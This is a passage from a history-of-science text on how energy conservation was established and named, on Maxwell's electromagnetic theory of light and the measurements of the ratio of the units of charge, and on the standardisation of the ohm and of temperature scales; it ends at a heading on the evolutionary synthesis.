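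Helmholtz's law depended on a mechanical theory of matter, while Mayer insisted that motion had to stop being motion before it could become heat. Physicists later dropped Helmholtz's restriction to central forces but kept the conservation of energy.

### Kuhn's twelve pioneers

In 1959 Thomas Kuhn asked why so many people came close to energy conservation between about 1830 and 1850. *Thermodynamics and Mechanical Equivalent of Heat* (Kipnis, 2014) lists the twelve pioneers Kuhn counted. Mayer, Joule, Colding and Helmholtz stated a general principle and applied it quantitatively. Carnot, Marc Séguin, Karl Holtzmann and Gustave Hirn calculated how much work is equivalent to a unit of heat but stated no general law. Karl Mohr, William Grove, Faraday and Justus von Liebig described a single indestructible force that takes many forms, but did not measure it.

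Kuhn proposed three main causes. Scientists had discovered many processes that convert one force into another, they were interested in the efficiency of engines, and some were influenced by *Naturphilosophie*, a German philosophical movement that emphasised the unity of nature.

Later historians challenged all three. Peter Heimann showed that physicists already knew of many conversion processes in the late eighteenth century, which makes it harder to explain why the law appeared in the 1840s. Still, the battery and electromagnetism came later and added many more examples. Engines clearly mattered to Joule, but neither Helmholtz nor Colding started from them. *Naturphilosophie* is the weakest of the three. Kenneth Caneva, who wrote a biography of Mayer, found no good evidence that it significantly influenced Mayer or Colding. Ørsted, who was an adherent, received Colding's idea coolly.

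Yehuda Elkana made the more basic objection that this was not a simultaneous discovery, because the pioneers worked on different problems and reached different results. As Katzir summarises his view, English researchers studied the efficiency of machines and showed that heat is a kind of motion, while a mostly German group studied animal heat and philosophical questions about conservation. Colding's ideas support Elkana. In 1856 Colding argued, contrary to the modern law, that thinking uses up the forces of nature, so that their total declines as intellectual life develops.

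Elkana was probably right about what the pioneers believed, but Mayer, Joule and Colding all calculated the same quantity, the ratio between heat and work. Later physicists could compare their numbers directly even though their theories disagreed.

Caneva and Katzir both returned to the question at a conference in Edinburgh in July 2026, according to AIP's *Conference spotlight* (2026). In *Kuhn Revisited*, Caneva raises the number of pioneers to twenty and gives a different set of causes. One is the growing acceptance of heat as the motion of molecules, which let scientists apply the conservation of living force to it. Others are the many connections between natural powers, above all in the voltaic pile (Volta's battery), and measurements of the equivalence between heat and work. He gives central roles to Faraday, for his argument about the battery, and to Liebig, whose confused criticism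 of vital forces prompted both Mayer and Helmholtz to think about how organisms produce heat and work.

Caneva also finds that nearly all the pioneers were in contact with others or knew of their relevant work, and that Mayer's papers were much better known than historians had thought. Kuhn believed that Mayer, Joule and Colding had worked in complete ignorance of one another. If Caneva is right, the number of pioneers is weaker evidence that the discovery was bound to happen, because some may have been developing the same published arguments. But his abstract does not specify who had read what and when, and a pioneer who knew a few relevant papers could still have made the main step alone.

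Katzir's *The Emergence of Energy Conservation* emphasises developments in mechanics. The concept of work, which grew out of discussions of power lost in machines, gave scientists a way to quantify conversions. It helped connect different fields because scientists could use it for a falling weight, a steam engine or an electric motor.

### A fixed exchange rate

An experiment Grove performed for lecture audiences shows the limits of simply connecting the forces. He let light fall on a photographic plate in water. This caused a chemical reaction, which produced an electric current, and the current moved a magnetic needle and heated a metal coil. The experiment showed that the forces could produce one another but not in what amounts, so almost any measurement would have been compatible with the idea that they were related.

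Joule's claim was much riskier. If *W* is the work that disappears and *Q* the heat that appears, then

*W* = *JQ*,

where *J* must be the same for every material and method. Suppose instead that friction turned 770 foot-pounds into a unit of heat, but an engine produced 838 foot-pounds for each unit of heat it used up. The engine could drive the friction apparatus, replace the heat it had used and have 68 foot-pounds left over, so it would be a source of unlimited work. Joule's early results differed by more than this, and only better measurements could show whether the differences were real.

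The same reasoning extends to other forms of energy. Five forms make ten pairs, but the exchange rates for four suitably chosen pairs determine the other six. For example, if we know how much heat a given amount of work produces and how much heat an electric current produces, we can predict how much work it takes to generate the current. Measurements of different conversions therefore became evidence about one another. Maxwell later used another constant, the ratio of two electrical units, to connect electricity with light.

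The idea came before the number, whereas Kepler's rule came before Newton's theory. Joule looked for a constant because he suspected that heat and work were convertible. But the data for Mayer's calculation were much older than his paper. Carnot, who died in 1832, had changed his mind about caloric and calculated a value equivalent to about 3.6 J per calorie in notes unpublished until 1878. Scientists could have found the regularity earlier, but most had no reason to calculate it while they thought heat was indestructible.

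Kipnis provides some evidence that contemporaries cared mainly about the exchange rate. He examined about 200 papers and books from the three decades after Mayer's and Joule's first publications, and found that "mechanical equivalent of heat" was by far the most popular concept. Of the 61 papers he counted from 1851 to 1861, 42 cited Joule and 13 cited Mayer, but only 2 cited Liebig and none cited Faraday or Grove. He chose the papers partly from bibliographies on heat, which may have favoured Joule, but the difference is large.

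### How "energy" acquired its meaning

None of the four had called the conserved quantity "energy". They mostly called it "force", a word that also meant a push or a pull, and the total of pushes and pulls is not constant. Mayer saw the problem and denied that gravity was a force, because it does not diminish when it makes bodies fall. Helmholtz was still using "force" in the winter of 1862–63, in a lecture also called *On The Conservation of Force*, but explained that he meant the amount of work a force could do. A weight that has driven a clock, for example, is as heavy at the bottom as at the top, but it can do no more work until someone winds the clock.

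"Energy" came into use gradually from the early 1850s, mainly through Thomson and the Scottish engineer William Rankine. By then Thomson and the German physicist Rudolf Clausius had reconciled Joule's results with Carnot's theory. An engine does need heat to pass from a hot body to a cold one, as Carnot had said, but some of the heat turns into work on the way. They could then define a body's internal energy *U* by how it changes. If the body absorbs heat *Q* and does work *W*,

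change in *U* = *JQ* − *W*.

This definition depends on the exchange rate *J*, because nobody can subtract foot-pounds from units of heat without it. It also works only if the change in *U* is the same however the body gets from one state to another, which experiments like Joule's supported.

The historian Crosbie Smith argues that energy conservation was less a discovery than part of a new way of doing physics that Thomson's circle constructed in northern Britain. His account explains the spread of the vocabulary better than it explains Joule's measurements. Katzir also points out that scientists across Europe had used similar arguments for decades.

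Even the definition of energy took time to settle. Maxwell defined it in 1871 as a body's capacity for doing work, and most textbooks still do. Some physics teachers object that this definition doesn't suit heat, since an engine cannot turn all of a body's heat into work. Kipnis says physicists manage without a rigorous general definition because they can treat energy as a number that depends on the state of a system.

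## Maxwell's theory of electricity, magnetism and light

In the 1850s two German physicists measured the ratio between two units of electric charge, which was a speed close to that of light. The Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell explained the match in the 1860s with a theory in which light is a wave of electric and magnetic forces. Physicists in continental Europe mostly rejected or ignored the theory until the late 1880s.

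### Electricity and magnetism before Maxwell

Charles-Augustin Coulomb found in the 1780s that the force between two electric charges falls with the square of the distance, and that the force between magnetic poles does the same. The two forces seemed unrelated until 1820, when Ørsted saw a current move a magnetised needle. André-Marie Ampère then worked out how currents act on each other. Parallel wires attract if their currents run in the same direction and repel if the currents run in opposite directions. In 1831 Faraday wound two coils around an iron ring and found that a current in one could produce a current in the other, but only while he was switching the first current on or off.

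Faraday connected magnetism with light in 1845. He passed polarised light, which vibrates in a single plane, through heavy glass in a strong magnetic field, and the plane of vibration turned. The next year he suggested that light might be a disturbance travelling along lines of force, the curves that iron filings trace around a magnet. Longair (2015) writes in *'…a paper …I hold to be great guns'* that most of Faraday's contemporaries were sceptical.

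### Two units of charge

Physicists could measure charge by the force between charged bodies or by the force between currents. In the first, electrostatic system, two equal charges *q* at a distance *r* repel each other with a force *F* = *q*²/*r*², so

*q* = *r*√*F*.

In the electromagnetic system, two long parallel wires a distance *d* apart, each carrying a current *i*, attract each other with a force *F* = 2*i*²*l*/*d* on a length *l*. Since *l*/*d* is a pure number, the current is proportional to √*F*. Charge is current multiplied by time, so it is proportional to *t*√*F*. The same charge is a length times √*F* in the electrostatic system and a time times √*F* in the electromagnetic system. Dividing the first by the second gives a length over a time, which is a speed. In *On a Method of Making a Direct Comparison* (1868), Maxwell points out that this speed is the same whatever units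 of length, time and mass we choose.

The speed also has a physical meaning. If two long parallel rods a distance *d* apart each carry a charge λ per unit length and move lengthwise together at speed *u*, their charges repel each other, but the moving charges are also currents, which attract. With *v* electrostatic units in one electromagnetic unit of charge, the repulsion per unit length is 2λ²/*d* and the attraction is 2(λ*u*/*v*)²/*d*, so they balance when *u* = *v*. At ordinary speeds the attraction is tiny by comparison, so *v* must be very large.

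### Weber's law and the factor of √2

The leading theory of electricity around 1850 was Wilhelm Weber's, according to *The construction of Electromagnetism* (2019). In 1846 Weber had combined the results of Coulomb, Ampère and Faraday in one formula for the force between two charges *e* and *e*′. In terms of *v*, it is

*F* = (*ee*′/*r*²) [1 − *ṙ*²/(2*v*²) + *r r̈*/*v*²],

where *ṙ* is the rate at which the distance *r* changes and *r̈* is the rate at which *ṙ* changes. For charges at rest, this is Coulomb's law. Weber thought of a current as equal flows of positive and negative electricity in opposite directions. If two parallel wires carry currents the same way, like charges travel side by side and only Coulomb's force acts between them. Opposite charges pass each other, and the *r̈* term strengthens their attraction. The Coulomb forces cancel, and the small extra attraction is the one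 Ampère had described. When a current changes, its charges accelerate, and the formula then gives Faraday's induction.

Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch measured the constant in this formula in 1856. They charged a Leyden jar, shared its charge with a large metal ball, and worked out the jar's charge from the repulsion between small charged balls in a torsion balance. They then discharged the jar through a galvanometer, an instrument in which a current deflects a magnetic needle. A column of water in the circuit slowed the discharge enough to prevent sparks between the windings. The size of the needle's swing gave the same charge in electromagnetic units.

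They found that, with lengths measured in millimetres, a current of one electromagnetic unit carries 155,370 million electrostatic units of positive electricity past a point each second. In Weber's model, an equal amount of negative electricity flows the other way, so *v* is twice this, or 310,740 kilometres per second.

Weber's own constant was larger, at 439,450 km/s. It is the relative speed, *ṙ* = √2 *v*, at which the force between two charges disappears if they move steadily along the line between them, so that *r̈* is zero. In *Electrodynamic Measurements in Particular Attributing Mechanical Units to Measures of Current Intensity* (1857), Weber and Kohlrausch compared this constant with the speed of light, but noted only that it was significantly greater. They added that light's speed is that of a wave and not of a moving body.

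In 1857 Gustav Kirchhoff used Weber's theory to calculate how an electrical disturbance travels along a wire, and Weber independently got the same result. If the wire's resistance is negligible, the speed is Weber's constant divided by √2, whatever the wire's thickness. The journal editor Johann Christian Poggendorff noted in *Comment on the Paper by Prof. Kirchhoff* (1857) that this was very nearly the speed of light. Physicists therefore knew of an electrical wave that travelled at about the speed of light four years before Maxwell connected light with electromagnetism.

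### From lines of force to field equations

Maxwell developed his theory in three stages. In *On Faraday's Lines of Force* (1856), he compared magnetic lines of force to the flow of an imaginary incompressible fluid. The fluid slows where its streamlines spread apart, just as magnetic force weakens where its lines spread apart, so the same equations describe both. The analogy let Maxwell put Faraday's ideas into mathematical form without assuming that the fluid existed.

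In *On Physical Lines of Force* (1861–62), Maxwell described a mechanism in which tiny cells fill all of space and spin around the magnetic lines, faster where the magnetic force is stronger. Neighbouring cells that spin the same way would rub against each other, so he put small particles between them, like the idle wheels in a machine. In a conductor these particles can move along, and their movement is an electric current. When a current starts in one wire, it sets the nearest cells spinning. As the spin spreads outwards, it pushes the particles in a second wire in the opposite direction to the first current, until the cells on both sides of them spin equally fast. This explains why Faraday saw an effect only when the first current changed.

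The particles in an insulator cannot move along, but Maxwell supposed that an electric force could shift them slightly against the elasticity of the cells. An elastic medium can carry waves, and he calculated their speed from Weber and Kohlrausch's measurement. In a letter to Faraday of October 1861, which Today in Science History reproduces, he gave the result as 193,088 miles per second and Hippolyte Fizeau's measurement of the speed of light as 193,118. He wrote that the coincidence was "not merely numerical" and that he had worked out the formulae before he saw Weber's figure. In 1865 he gave a higher value for Fizeau's result, which widened the difference to more than 1%.

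Maxwell called the idle wheels "somewhat awkward" and did not claim they were real. He left them out of *A Dynamical Theory of the Electromagnetic Field* (1865), which has twenty equations for twenty quantities. The electromagnetic field is the part of space around electric and magnetic bodies, and the equations describe its condition at every point. Maxwell still believed that a medium, the ether, filled this space, but his results did not depend on how it worked. He wrote that mechanical terms such as "electric elasticity" were only illustrations, but he meant literally that the space around the bodies contains energy.

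### Displacement current

The most important new term in the equations came from those shifted particles. It is easiest to understand with a capacitor, two metal plates separated by a gap. In modern notation, Ampère's law relates the magnetic field around any closed loop to the current through a surface with that loop as its edge. Suppose the loop surrounds the wire leading to one plate. A flat surface across the loop cuts the wire, so the current through it is *I*. But we could equally well choose a bag-shaped surface that passes between the plates, where no current crosses it. The law would then give two different magnetic fields for the same loop.

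If the plates have area *A* and charge *Q*, the electric field between them is *E* = *Q*/(ε₀*A*), where ε₀ is a constant. While the capacitor is charging, *Q* grows at the rate *I*, so

ε₀*A* × (rate of change of *E*) = *I*.

Maxwell counted the quantity on the left as a current, called the displacement current. Both surfaces then give the same answer, and a changing electric field produces a magnetic field just as a current in a wire does.

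Maxwell got the idea of the displacement current from his elastic cells, and its meaning changed when he dropped them. *Maxwell*, a set of lecture notes based on a history by Olivier Darrigol, explains that in 1861 the displacement current was part of the current in the conductor. In 1865 Maxwell treated it as a separate contribution and added it to the conductor's current to get a total that always flows in closed loops.

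### The speed of the waves

A changing magnetic field produces an electric field, as Faraday had found, and with displacement current the reverse is also true. The two can therefore sustain each other in empty space. Suppose an electric field *E* and a magnetic field *B*, at right angles to each other, both vary along a third direction *x*. The two laws become

∂*E*/∂*x* = −∂*B*/∂*t* and ∂*B*/∂*x* = −μ₀ε₀ ∂*E*/∂*t*,

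where μ₀ is the constant in the law for currents. If the pattern moves along *x* at speed *V* without changing shape, its rate of change at a fixed point is −*V* times its slope. The first equation then gives *E* = *VB* and the second gives *B* = μ₀ε₀*VE*. Substituting one into the other,

*V* = 1/√(μ₀ε₀).

With μ₀ = 4π × 10⁻⁷ and ε₀ = 8.85 × 10⁻¹² in SI units, *V* is about 3.00 × 10⁸ metres per second. Without displacement current, the right side of the second equation would be zero, so there would be no wave.

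The constant ε₀ determines the force between charges and μ₀ the force between currents. The ratio of the two units of charge is also 1/√(μ₀ε₀), as Assis (2000) shows in *The Meaning of the Constant c in Weber's Electrodynamics*. Weber and Kohlrausch had thus measured the speed of Maxwell's waves without knowing it. In 1865 Maxwell compared their figure with three values for the speed of light:

| Measurement | Speed (km/s) |
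|---|---|
| Ratio of the units of charge (Weber and Kohlrausch) | 310,740 |
| Light (Fizeau) | 314,858 |
| Light (Léon Foucault) | 298,000 |
| Light, from the aberration of starlight | 308,000 |

Aberration is the small change in a star's apparent direction caused by the Earth's motion. The optical values differed from one another by up to 6%, and the electrical value lay between them. Weber and Kohlrausch's figure was 3.7% higher than the modern speed of light, 299,792 km/s. Maxwell's 1868 measurement of the ratio gave 288,000 km/s, which was 3.9% too low. With errors this large, the match might not have been exact, but there was no obvious reason for the numbers to be even roughly equal unless light was electromagnetic.

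Maxwell also derived results that did not depend on this match. The waves must vibrate at right angles to their direction of travel, as light does, and conductors should generally be opaque. For a transparent, non-magnetic insulator, the square of the refractive index should equal the factor by which the material increases a capacitor's capacitance. This last result assumes that the material responds to light as it does to slowly changing fields, which is often false. Water increases capacitance about 80 times, but the square of its refractive index, 1.33, is only about 1.8, because its molecules cannot turn quickly enough to follow the vibrations of light.

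Maxwell cited Faraday's rotation of polarised light as evidence that something rotates in a magnetic field, but his 1865 equations do not predict the effect without further assumptions about the material.

### Reception and Hertz's experiments

Maxwell praised Weber's theory as "exceedingly ingenious, and wonderfully comprehensive", and accepted that it was consistent with energy conservation. His stated objection was that forces acting at a distance and depending on velocity raised too many mechanical difficulties for the theory to be final. Weber's supporters could reply that Maxwell's ether was no less mysterious. They had also considered light, and in 1858 Carl Neumann had tried to explain Faraday's rotation of polarized light with electric forces.

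Morrison (2000), in *Maxwell's Unification of Electromagnetism and Optics*, counts 15 years between Maxwell's *Treatise on Electricity and Magnetism* (1873) and the theory's acceptance on the Continent. Even in Britain, William Thomson was highly critical of it, although he favoured field theories. French physicists were uneasy about Maxwell's mechanical models, and Longair thinks the idle wheels contributed to their unease.

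Heinrich Hertz provided much stronger evidence in Karlsruhe in 1887 and 1888. He made sparks jump across a gap between two conductors, which made charge surge back and forth tens of millions of times a second. This produced faint sparks across a tiny gap in a loop of wire some distance away. In 1887 he found that a large block of insulating material near the apparatus affected these faint sparks much as a piece of metal did, as would be expected if changing electric forces in an insulator act as a current.

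The next year Hertz reflected the waves from a sheet of zinc. The outgoing and returning waves combined into a fixed pattern, and the sparks in the loop grew weak at points half a wavelength apart. Multiplying the wavelength by the frequency gives the speed. Hertz had to calculate the frequency from the dimensions of his apparatus, so his value for the speed was rough, but it showed that the effect took time to cross the room. He then showed that shorter waves, about 66 centimetres long, could be reflected, refracted by a prism of pitch and polarised.

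These results were hard to reconcile with Weber's law. Hertz's waves crossed the air, whereas Kirchhoff's had travelled along a wire. In Weber's formula, the force between two charges at any moment depends on their positions and motions at that moment, with no delay for anything to travel between them.

### Whether unification counted as evidence for Maxwell

Morrison argues that unifying light with electromagnetism gave physicists little reason to accept Maxwell's theory, and that even Maxwell did not offer its unifying power as evidence. She uses this case to argue against the general view that unification makes a theory more likely to be true.

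Maxwell's remarks in 1865 support her only in part. He wrote that the agreement between the speeds gave "strong reason to conclude" that light is an electromagnetic disturbance. He also emphasised that the measurements were independent, since Weber and Kohlrausch had used light only to see their instruments and Foucault had used no electricity or magnetism. His argument rests on evidence from two separate fields, much like Whewell's consilience. Maxwell also thought the agreement worth testing again, and he wrote in his 1868 paper that the ratio was more important for the theory of light than for telegraph cables.

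Maxwell used the agreement between electricity and optics to support a particular claim, that light is electromagnetic. He did not argue that his theory was better than Weber's because it covered more phenomena. Morrison is therefore right if "unifying power" means a general merit of the whole theory, but Maxwell did give weight to the agreement.

The slow reception is also hard to interpret. The unification did not persuade most physicists quickly, but they had other reasons to hesitate. The mathematics was difficult, and in 1865 the electrical side of the comparison rested on a single set of experiments.

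### What the field added

Kirchhoff and Weber knew of the numerical coincidence and had a theory that produced it, but their waves were movements of charge in a wire. Light crosses empty space, where Weber's theory had nothing that could carry a wave. Maxwell's field could carry one, because it has energy and changes over time even where there is no charge. The field was a bridging concept that let physicists use measurements on capacitors and coils to predict how light should behave. It also implied that electrical apparatus could produce waves that nobody had yet detected.

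Faraday had much of this idea in 1846. Maxwell called Faraday's proposal "the same in substance" as his own, except that Faraday had no data to calculate the speed. Weber and Kohlrausch supplied the data in 1856 while investigating a theory that did not involve a field.

The field was probably not the only way to join electromagnetism and light. In 1867 the Danish physicist Ludvig Lorenz also derived waves at the speed of light, by modifying Kirchhoff's equations so that electrical effects take time to travel. This delay may have been the essential step. The field explains it naturally, but physicists can also write it directly into a law of force.

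Maxwell also tried to extend his field theory to gravitation, which obeys the same inverse-square law as electricity and magnetism. Two like magnetic poles repel each other, but two masses attract, so the energy of a gravitational field would have to be lower where gravity is stronger. Maxwell assumed that energy could never be negative, which meant that space with no gravitational force must contain an enormous amount of energy. He could not understand how a medium could have this property and gave up the attempt.

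## The ohm and other agreed units

Maxwell could test his theory of light only as well as experimenters could measure electricity, and around 1860 they had no shared units for doing so. Telegraph engineers measured resistance constantly, for example to find where a line was touching the ground. An engineer who knew the resistance of a mile of wire could measure from one end and work out the distance to the fault. But each company used its own length of wire as a standard, according to Jayson (2015) in *The Daniell Cell, Ohm's Law and the Emergence of the International System*. One unit was 25 feet of copper wire weighing 345 grains, and another was a German mile of iron wire. Impurities change copper's resistance considerably, so even two wires made to the same description could differ. Hunt (2020) explains in *Units and Standards* that until electricians had common standards, those in one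 laboratory could hardly use accurate measurements from another.

### Absolute units and the mercury column

The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss had found a way to avoid relying on local standards in 1832, while studying the Earth's magnetism. He set the constant in Coulomb's law for magnetic poles to 1, so that two unit poles a unit distance apart repel each other with a unit of force. Anyone who could measure length, mass and time could then measure magnetism in the same units. Weber extended the method to electricity. Physicists call such units absolute, meaning that simple laws tie them to mechanical units.

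Resistance, oddly, has the dimensions of a speed in electromagnetic units. A current *i* in a resistance *R* produces heat at the rate *i*²*R*, and a rate of doing work has the dimensions of a force multiplied by a speed. Since *i*² has the dimensions of a force in these units, *R* must have those of a speed.

The German engineer Werner Siemens proposed a simpler unit, the resistance at 0 °C of a column of mercury 1 metre long and 1 square millimetre in cross-section. Mercury is easy to purify, so a laboratory could make its own standard without difficult electrical experiments. But the unit had no simple relation to work or heat, so someone would still have to measure how much heat a given current produces in that resistance.

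In 1861 the British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee on electrical standards at William Thomson's request. The committee chose an absolute unit of resistance, but that unit, 1 centimetre per second, was far too small for telegraphy, so they multiplied it by 10⁹. The result, later called the ohm, was meant to be 10,000 kilometres per second. It is only about 6% larger than Siemens's unit. The volt was a similar compromise. It was the multiple of the absolute unit closest to the voltage of the Daniell cell, the telegraph companies' usual battery.

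### The spinning coil

The committee then had to find out which pieces of wire had a resistance of one ohm. Maxwell, the engineer Fleeming Jenkin and their colleagues did this between 1862 and 1864 with a method of Thomson's. They spun a coil of wire about a vertical axis in the Earth's magnetic field, which produced a current in the coil, and the current deflected a small magnet hanging at the centre. If the coil has *n* turns of radius *a* and rotates at angular speed ω, the magnet turns through an angle φ given approximately by

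tan φ = π²*n*²*a*ω/*R*.

The strength of the Earth's field cancels out, because a stronger field produces a larger current but also holds the magnet more firmly. The experimenters needed only a length, a number of turns, a speed of rotation and an angle. For example, a coil of 300 turns with a radius of 16 cm and a resistance of 4 ohms, spinning five times a second, would deflect the magnet by about 6°.

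In practice the results depended on which way the coil turned, in two cases by more than 7%. The American physicist Henry Rowland examined the experiments in his 1878 paper *Research on the Absolute Unit of Electrical Resistance* and suspected that currents in the apparatus's heavy metal frame caused the difference. The committee averaged the results from the two directions, which removed most of the effect but perhaps not all.

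In 1865 the committee had a set of standard coils made and offered copies for sale, according to Grant and Thompson (2019), in *Standardization of the Ohm as a Unit of Electrical Resistance, 1861-1867*. Coils went to scientists and telegraph directors in several countries, but in 1881 the world still used 15 units of resistance, 12 of electromotive force (voltage) and 10 of current. An international congress in Paris that year endorsed the committee's definitions and called for a mercury column to represent the ohm, so Siemens's method was kept as a way to reproduce his rivals' unit. Silsbee (1949), in *Establishment and Maintenance of the Electrical Units*, reports that the column's official length was at first 106 cm, and that by 1893 electricians recognised 106.3 cm as more accurate.

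### Dimensional formulas

Absolute units come in different sizes, because one experimenter may use millimetres and milligrams and another centimetres and grams. In 1863 Maxwell, who was writing an explanation of the system with Jenkin, introduced a notation for converting between them. It expresses every unit as a combination of length *L*, mass *M* and time *T*. Force, for instance, is *ML*/*T*². For charge and resistance, the two electrical systems give

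| | Electrostatic | Electromagnetic |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | √(*ML*³)/*T* | √(*ML*) |
| Resistance | *T*/*L* | *L*/*T* |

If we change from millimetres and milligrams to centimetres and grams, the unit of length grows 10 times and the unit of mass 1,000 times. The electromagnetic unit of charge therefore grows by √(10 × 1,000) = 100 times. Dividing the electrostatic formula for charge by the electromagnetic one gives *L*/*T*, the dimensions of the speed that Weber and Kohlrausch had measured.

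Many physicists found the notation strange because it applied algebra to units, and they were used to applying it only to numbers. It also did not quickly unite theorists with engineers. *Making sense of absolute measurement* (2017) describes Thomson's and Jenkin's attempts to explain the system to telegraph engineers, and concludes that joining electrical theory to telegraphic practice was much harder than historians had thought. In the preface to his 1873 textbook, *Electricity and Magnetism*, Jenkin complained that England almost had "two sciences of Electricity", one in ordinary textbooks and another scattered among practical electricians.

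### Maxwell's balance

Maxwell used the new unit in 1868 to measure *v*, the ratio of the units of charge, by balancing an electrostatic force against an electromagnetic one. One metal disk hung from a torsion balance, facing a second disk. A battery of up to 2,600 cells kept the disks at different voltages, so they attracted each other. Behind each disk was a coil of wire, and currents in opposite directions made the coils repel each other. Maxwell moved the second disk until the two forces balanced.

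If *E* is the voltage in electromagnetic units, *a* the radius of the hanging disk and *b* the gap, then

attraction = *E*²*a*²/(8*v*²*b*²).

With a current *y* in coils of *n* and *n*′ turns,

repulsion = 2π*nn*′*ky*²,

where *k* is a number that depends on the shape and spacing of the coils. Setting the forces equal gives

*v* = (*E*/*y*) × *a*/[4*b*√(π*nn*′*k*)].

A voltage divided by a current is a resistance, and everything else on the right is a pure number, so Maxwell didn't need to know the size of either force or the length of an inch. He found the voltage by passing a small current from the large battery through a resistance of 1.1 million ohms, and his colleague Charles Hockin compared this current with the one in the coils. In one run, the disks balanced about half an inch apart, *E*/*y* was 9,640 ohms and the pure number was 0.002984, so *v* was about 28.8 ohms.

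The twelve runs that Maxwell kept gave values from 28.43 to 29.47 ohms. Their average was 28.798 ohms, or 288,000 km/s at 10,000 km/s to the ohm. He stated a "probable error" of about one-sixth of one per cent, or 480 km/s, meaning that if all the errors were random, the average had an even chance of being within 480 km/s of the true value. If *v* is the speed of light, his average was nearly 12,000 km/s too low, about 24 times the probable error.

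The figures are consistent because the probable error measures precision, which is how closely repeated results agree, not accuracy, which is how close they are to the true value. An error that affects every run in the same way does not show up in their scatter. Maxwell found such an error during the experiment. In five runs he kept his hand on the screw that moved the fixed disk, and these averaged 27.39, about 5% lower than the rest. He eventually noticed that his touch made the disks attract each other even before he switched on the current, probably because electricity was leaking through the floor. If he had held the screw every time, the runs might have agreed well and all been wrong. He rejected these five for this fault before calculating any results, so he could not have been choosing the values he preferred.

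Maxwell also suggested a systematic error in Weber and Kohlrausch's value of 310,740 km/s. The glass of a Leyden jar absorbs some charge and releases it slowly. The jar would have partly recharged itself between discharges, which would make its capacity seem too large and *v* too high.

### The error in the ohm

An obvious possible cause of Maxwell's low value is an error in the ohm itself. He had warned that any correction to the unit must also be applied to his result. By 1878 two new determinations of the ohm, one German and one Danish, differed from the committee's by 2% in opposite directions. Rowland then made his own determination and found that the committee's ohm was about 0.9% smaller than intended.

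This made the disagreement worse. If an ohm is only 9,912 km/s, Maxwell's 28.798 ohms come to about 285,400 km/s, and the gap from the speed of light grows from 3.9% to 4.8%. The error in the unit had made the gap look smaller than it was. Rowland noticed that his correction moved both Maxwell's value and Thomson's further from the theory, but he was rightly cautious about blaming the theory, saying that experiments on the ratio had not yet reached the highest accuracy.

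Edward Rosa and Noah Dorsey later obtained 299,710 km/s at the US Bureau of Standards, as they reported in *A New Determination of the Ratio* in 1907. They believed this was correct to 1 part in 10,000, apart from any error in the ohm. It is about 80 km/s below the modern speed of light, or nearly 3 parts in 10,000. By then the official ohm was defined by a mercury column, and it turned out to be about 0.05% larger than the absolute ohm. Their result depends on the square root of the resistance, so correcting it means adding half that percentage, which gives about 299,783 km/s. In their case, the error in the ohm did account for most of the gap.

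### Thermometers and the law of expansion

Temperature is a harder case, because scientists could not simply agree on a standard object and copy it. A mercury thermometer divides the expansion of mercury between the freezing and boiling points of water into 100 equal parts. This gives correct temperatures only if mercury expands evenly. To check that, we would need to know the temperature at each point, which requires a thermometer we already trust.

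Thermometers filled with different liquids can give different readings at the same temperature. When a mercury thermometer reads 50°, a water thermometer with the same fixed points reads less than 30°. The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To infer a quantity from something observable, we need a law that connects them, but we can't test the law without independent values of the quantity.

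In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault made progress by requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other, without trying to show that any substance expanded evenly. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass failed this test, disagreeing by several degrees above 300 °C. Air thermometers agreed well even when he filled them to different pressures. This gave Regnault a reason to prefer air thermometers without assuming a law of expansion, but it did not prove them right, since instruments can share an error.

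Thomson wanted a temperature scale that did not depend on any particular substance, and in 1848 he proposed one based on Carnot's theory of engines. In its later form, the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat that a perfect, reversible engine takes in at the higher temperature to the heat it gives out at the lower. Suppose such an engine takes in 1,366 joules at the boiling point of water and gives out 1,000 at the freezing point. The ratio of the temperatures is then 1.366, so if the two are 100 degrees apart, the freezing point is 100/0.366, or about 273 degrees above absolute zero.

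Nobody can build a perfect engine, so Thomson and Joule had to connect this scale to real thermometers. They forced gases through a porous plug, a process that would leave the temperature of an ideal gas unchanged. Air cooled by about a quarter of a degree for each atmosphere of pressure it lost. They used measurements like this to calculate how far an air thermometer departs from the absolute scale. The difference is at most a few hundredths of a degree between the freezing and boiling points of water.

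They measured the cooling with ordinary thermometers, so the argument was still circular. But a 1% error in those thermometers would make the tiny correction wrong by only about 1%, which hardly matters. Chang calls this epistemic iteration. Scientists start from a standard they cannot fully justify, use it to develop a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first.

### Whether units come before theory

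One view is that researchers need shared units before they can build or test a general theory. Weber's careful 1862 measurement of resistance is good evidence for this. He related his result to Siemens's unit and to a coil sent by Thomson, but old Siemens standards varied by 1% or 2%, and the coil gave yet another value. Rowland concluded that nobody could say exactly what Weber had found. Maxwell gave his result in terms of a coil that other laboratories had copies of, so Rowland could correct the result ten years later without repeating the experiment. Chemists also had trouble comparing their results until they agreed on atomic weights after Karlsruhe.

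The opposite view is that units and theories develop together. The committee needed the laws of induction to interpret its spinning-coil experiment. The Royal Society received Maxwell's field theory of light in October 1864, before the standard coils were issued, and the measurement he relied on did not involve the ohm. Theory also helped correct the unit. Joule had measured the heat that a current produces in a wire, and energy conservation let him calculate the wire's resistance. In 1868 Maxwell reported that the committee's unit was 1.2% smaller than the one Joule's experiments implied. Rowland's correction brought Joule's electrical value for the mechanical equivalent of heat close to the value Joule had obtained from friction.

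Even Ohm's law depends partly on the choice of units. In 1893 a congress in Chicago gave the ohm, the ampere and the volt separate physical standards. As Silsbee explains, one ampere through one ohm then no longer had to produce exactly one volt, and experimenters would have to measure the difference. In 1908 a conference in London solved the problem by defining the volt in terms of the ohm and the ampere.

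The second view seems closer to how scientists arrive at a correct unit, but a unit can be useful before it is correct. The committee's coils were wrong by about 1% and still let laboratories compare results, because the copies were all wrong by nearly the same amount. Maxwell did not need the ohm to invent the field theory, but he needed something like it to test the theory precisely, although Weber and Kohlrausch had managed a rough test without it. Nearly forty years later, Rosa and Dorsey still found that every method of measuring the ratio without the ohm had other, larger uncertainties.

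## The evolutionary synthesis of Mendel and Darwin

Between about 1918 and 1950, biologists combined Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection with Gregor Mendel's theory of heredity in the evolutionary synthesis, or modern synthesis. Many had previously thought the two theories were incompatible, because Darwin's seemed to need small, continuous differences between individuals and Mendel's dealt with sharp ones.

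### Blending inheritance

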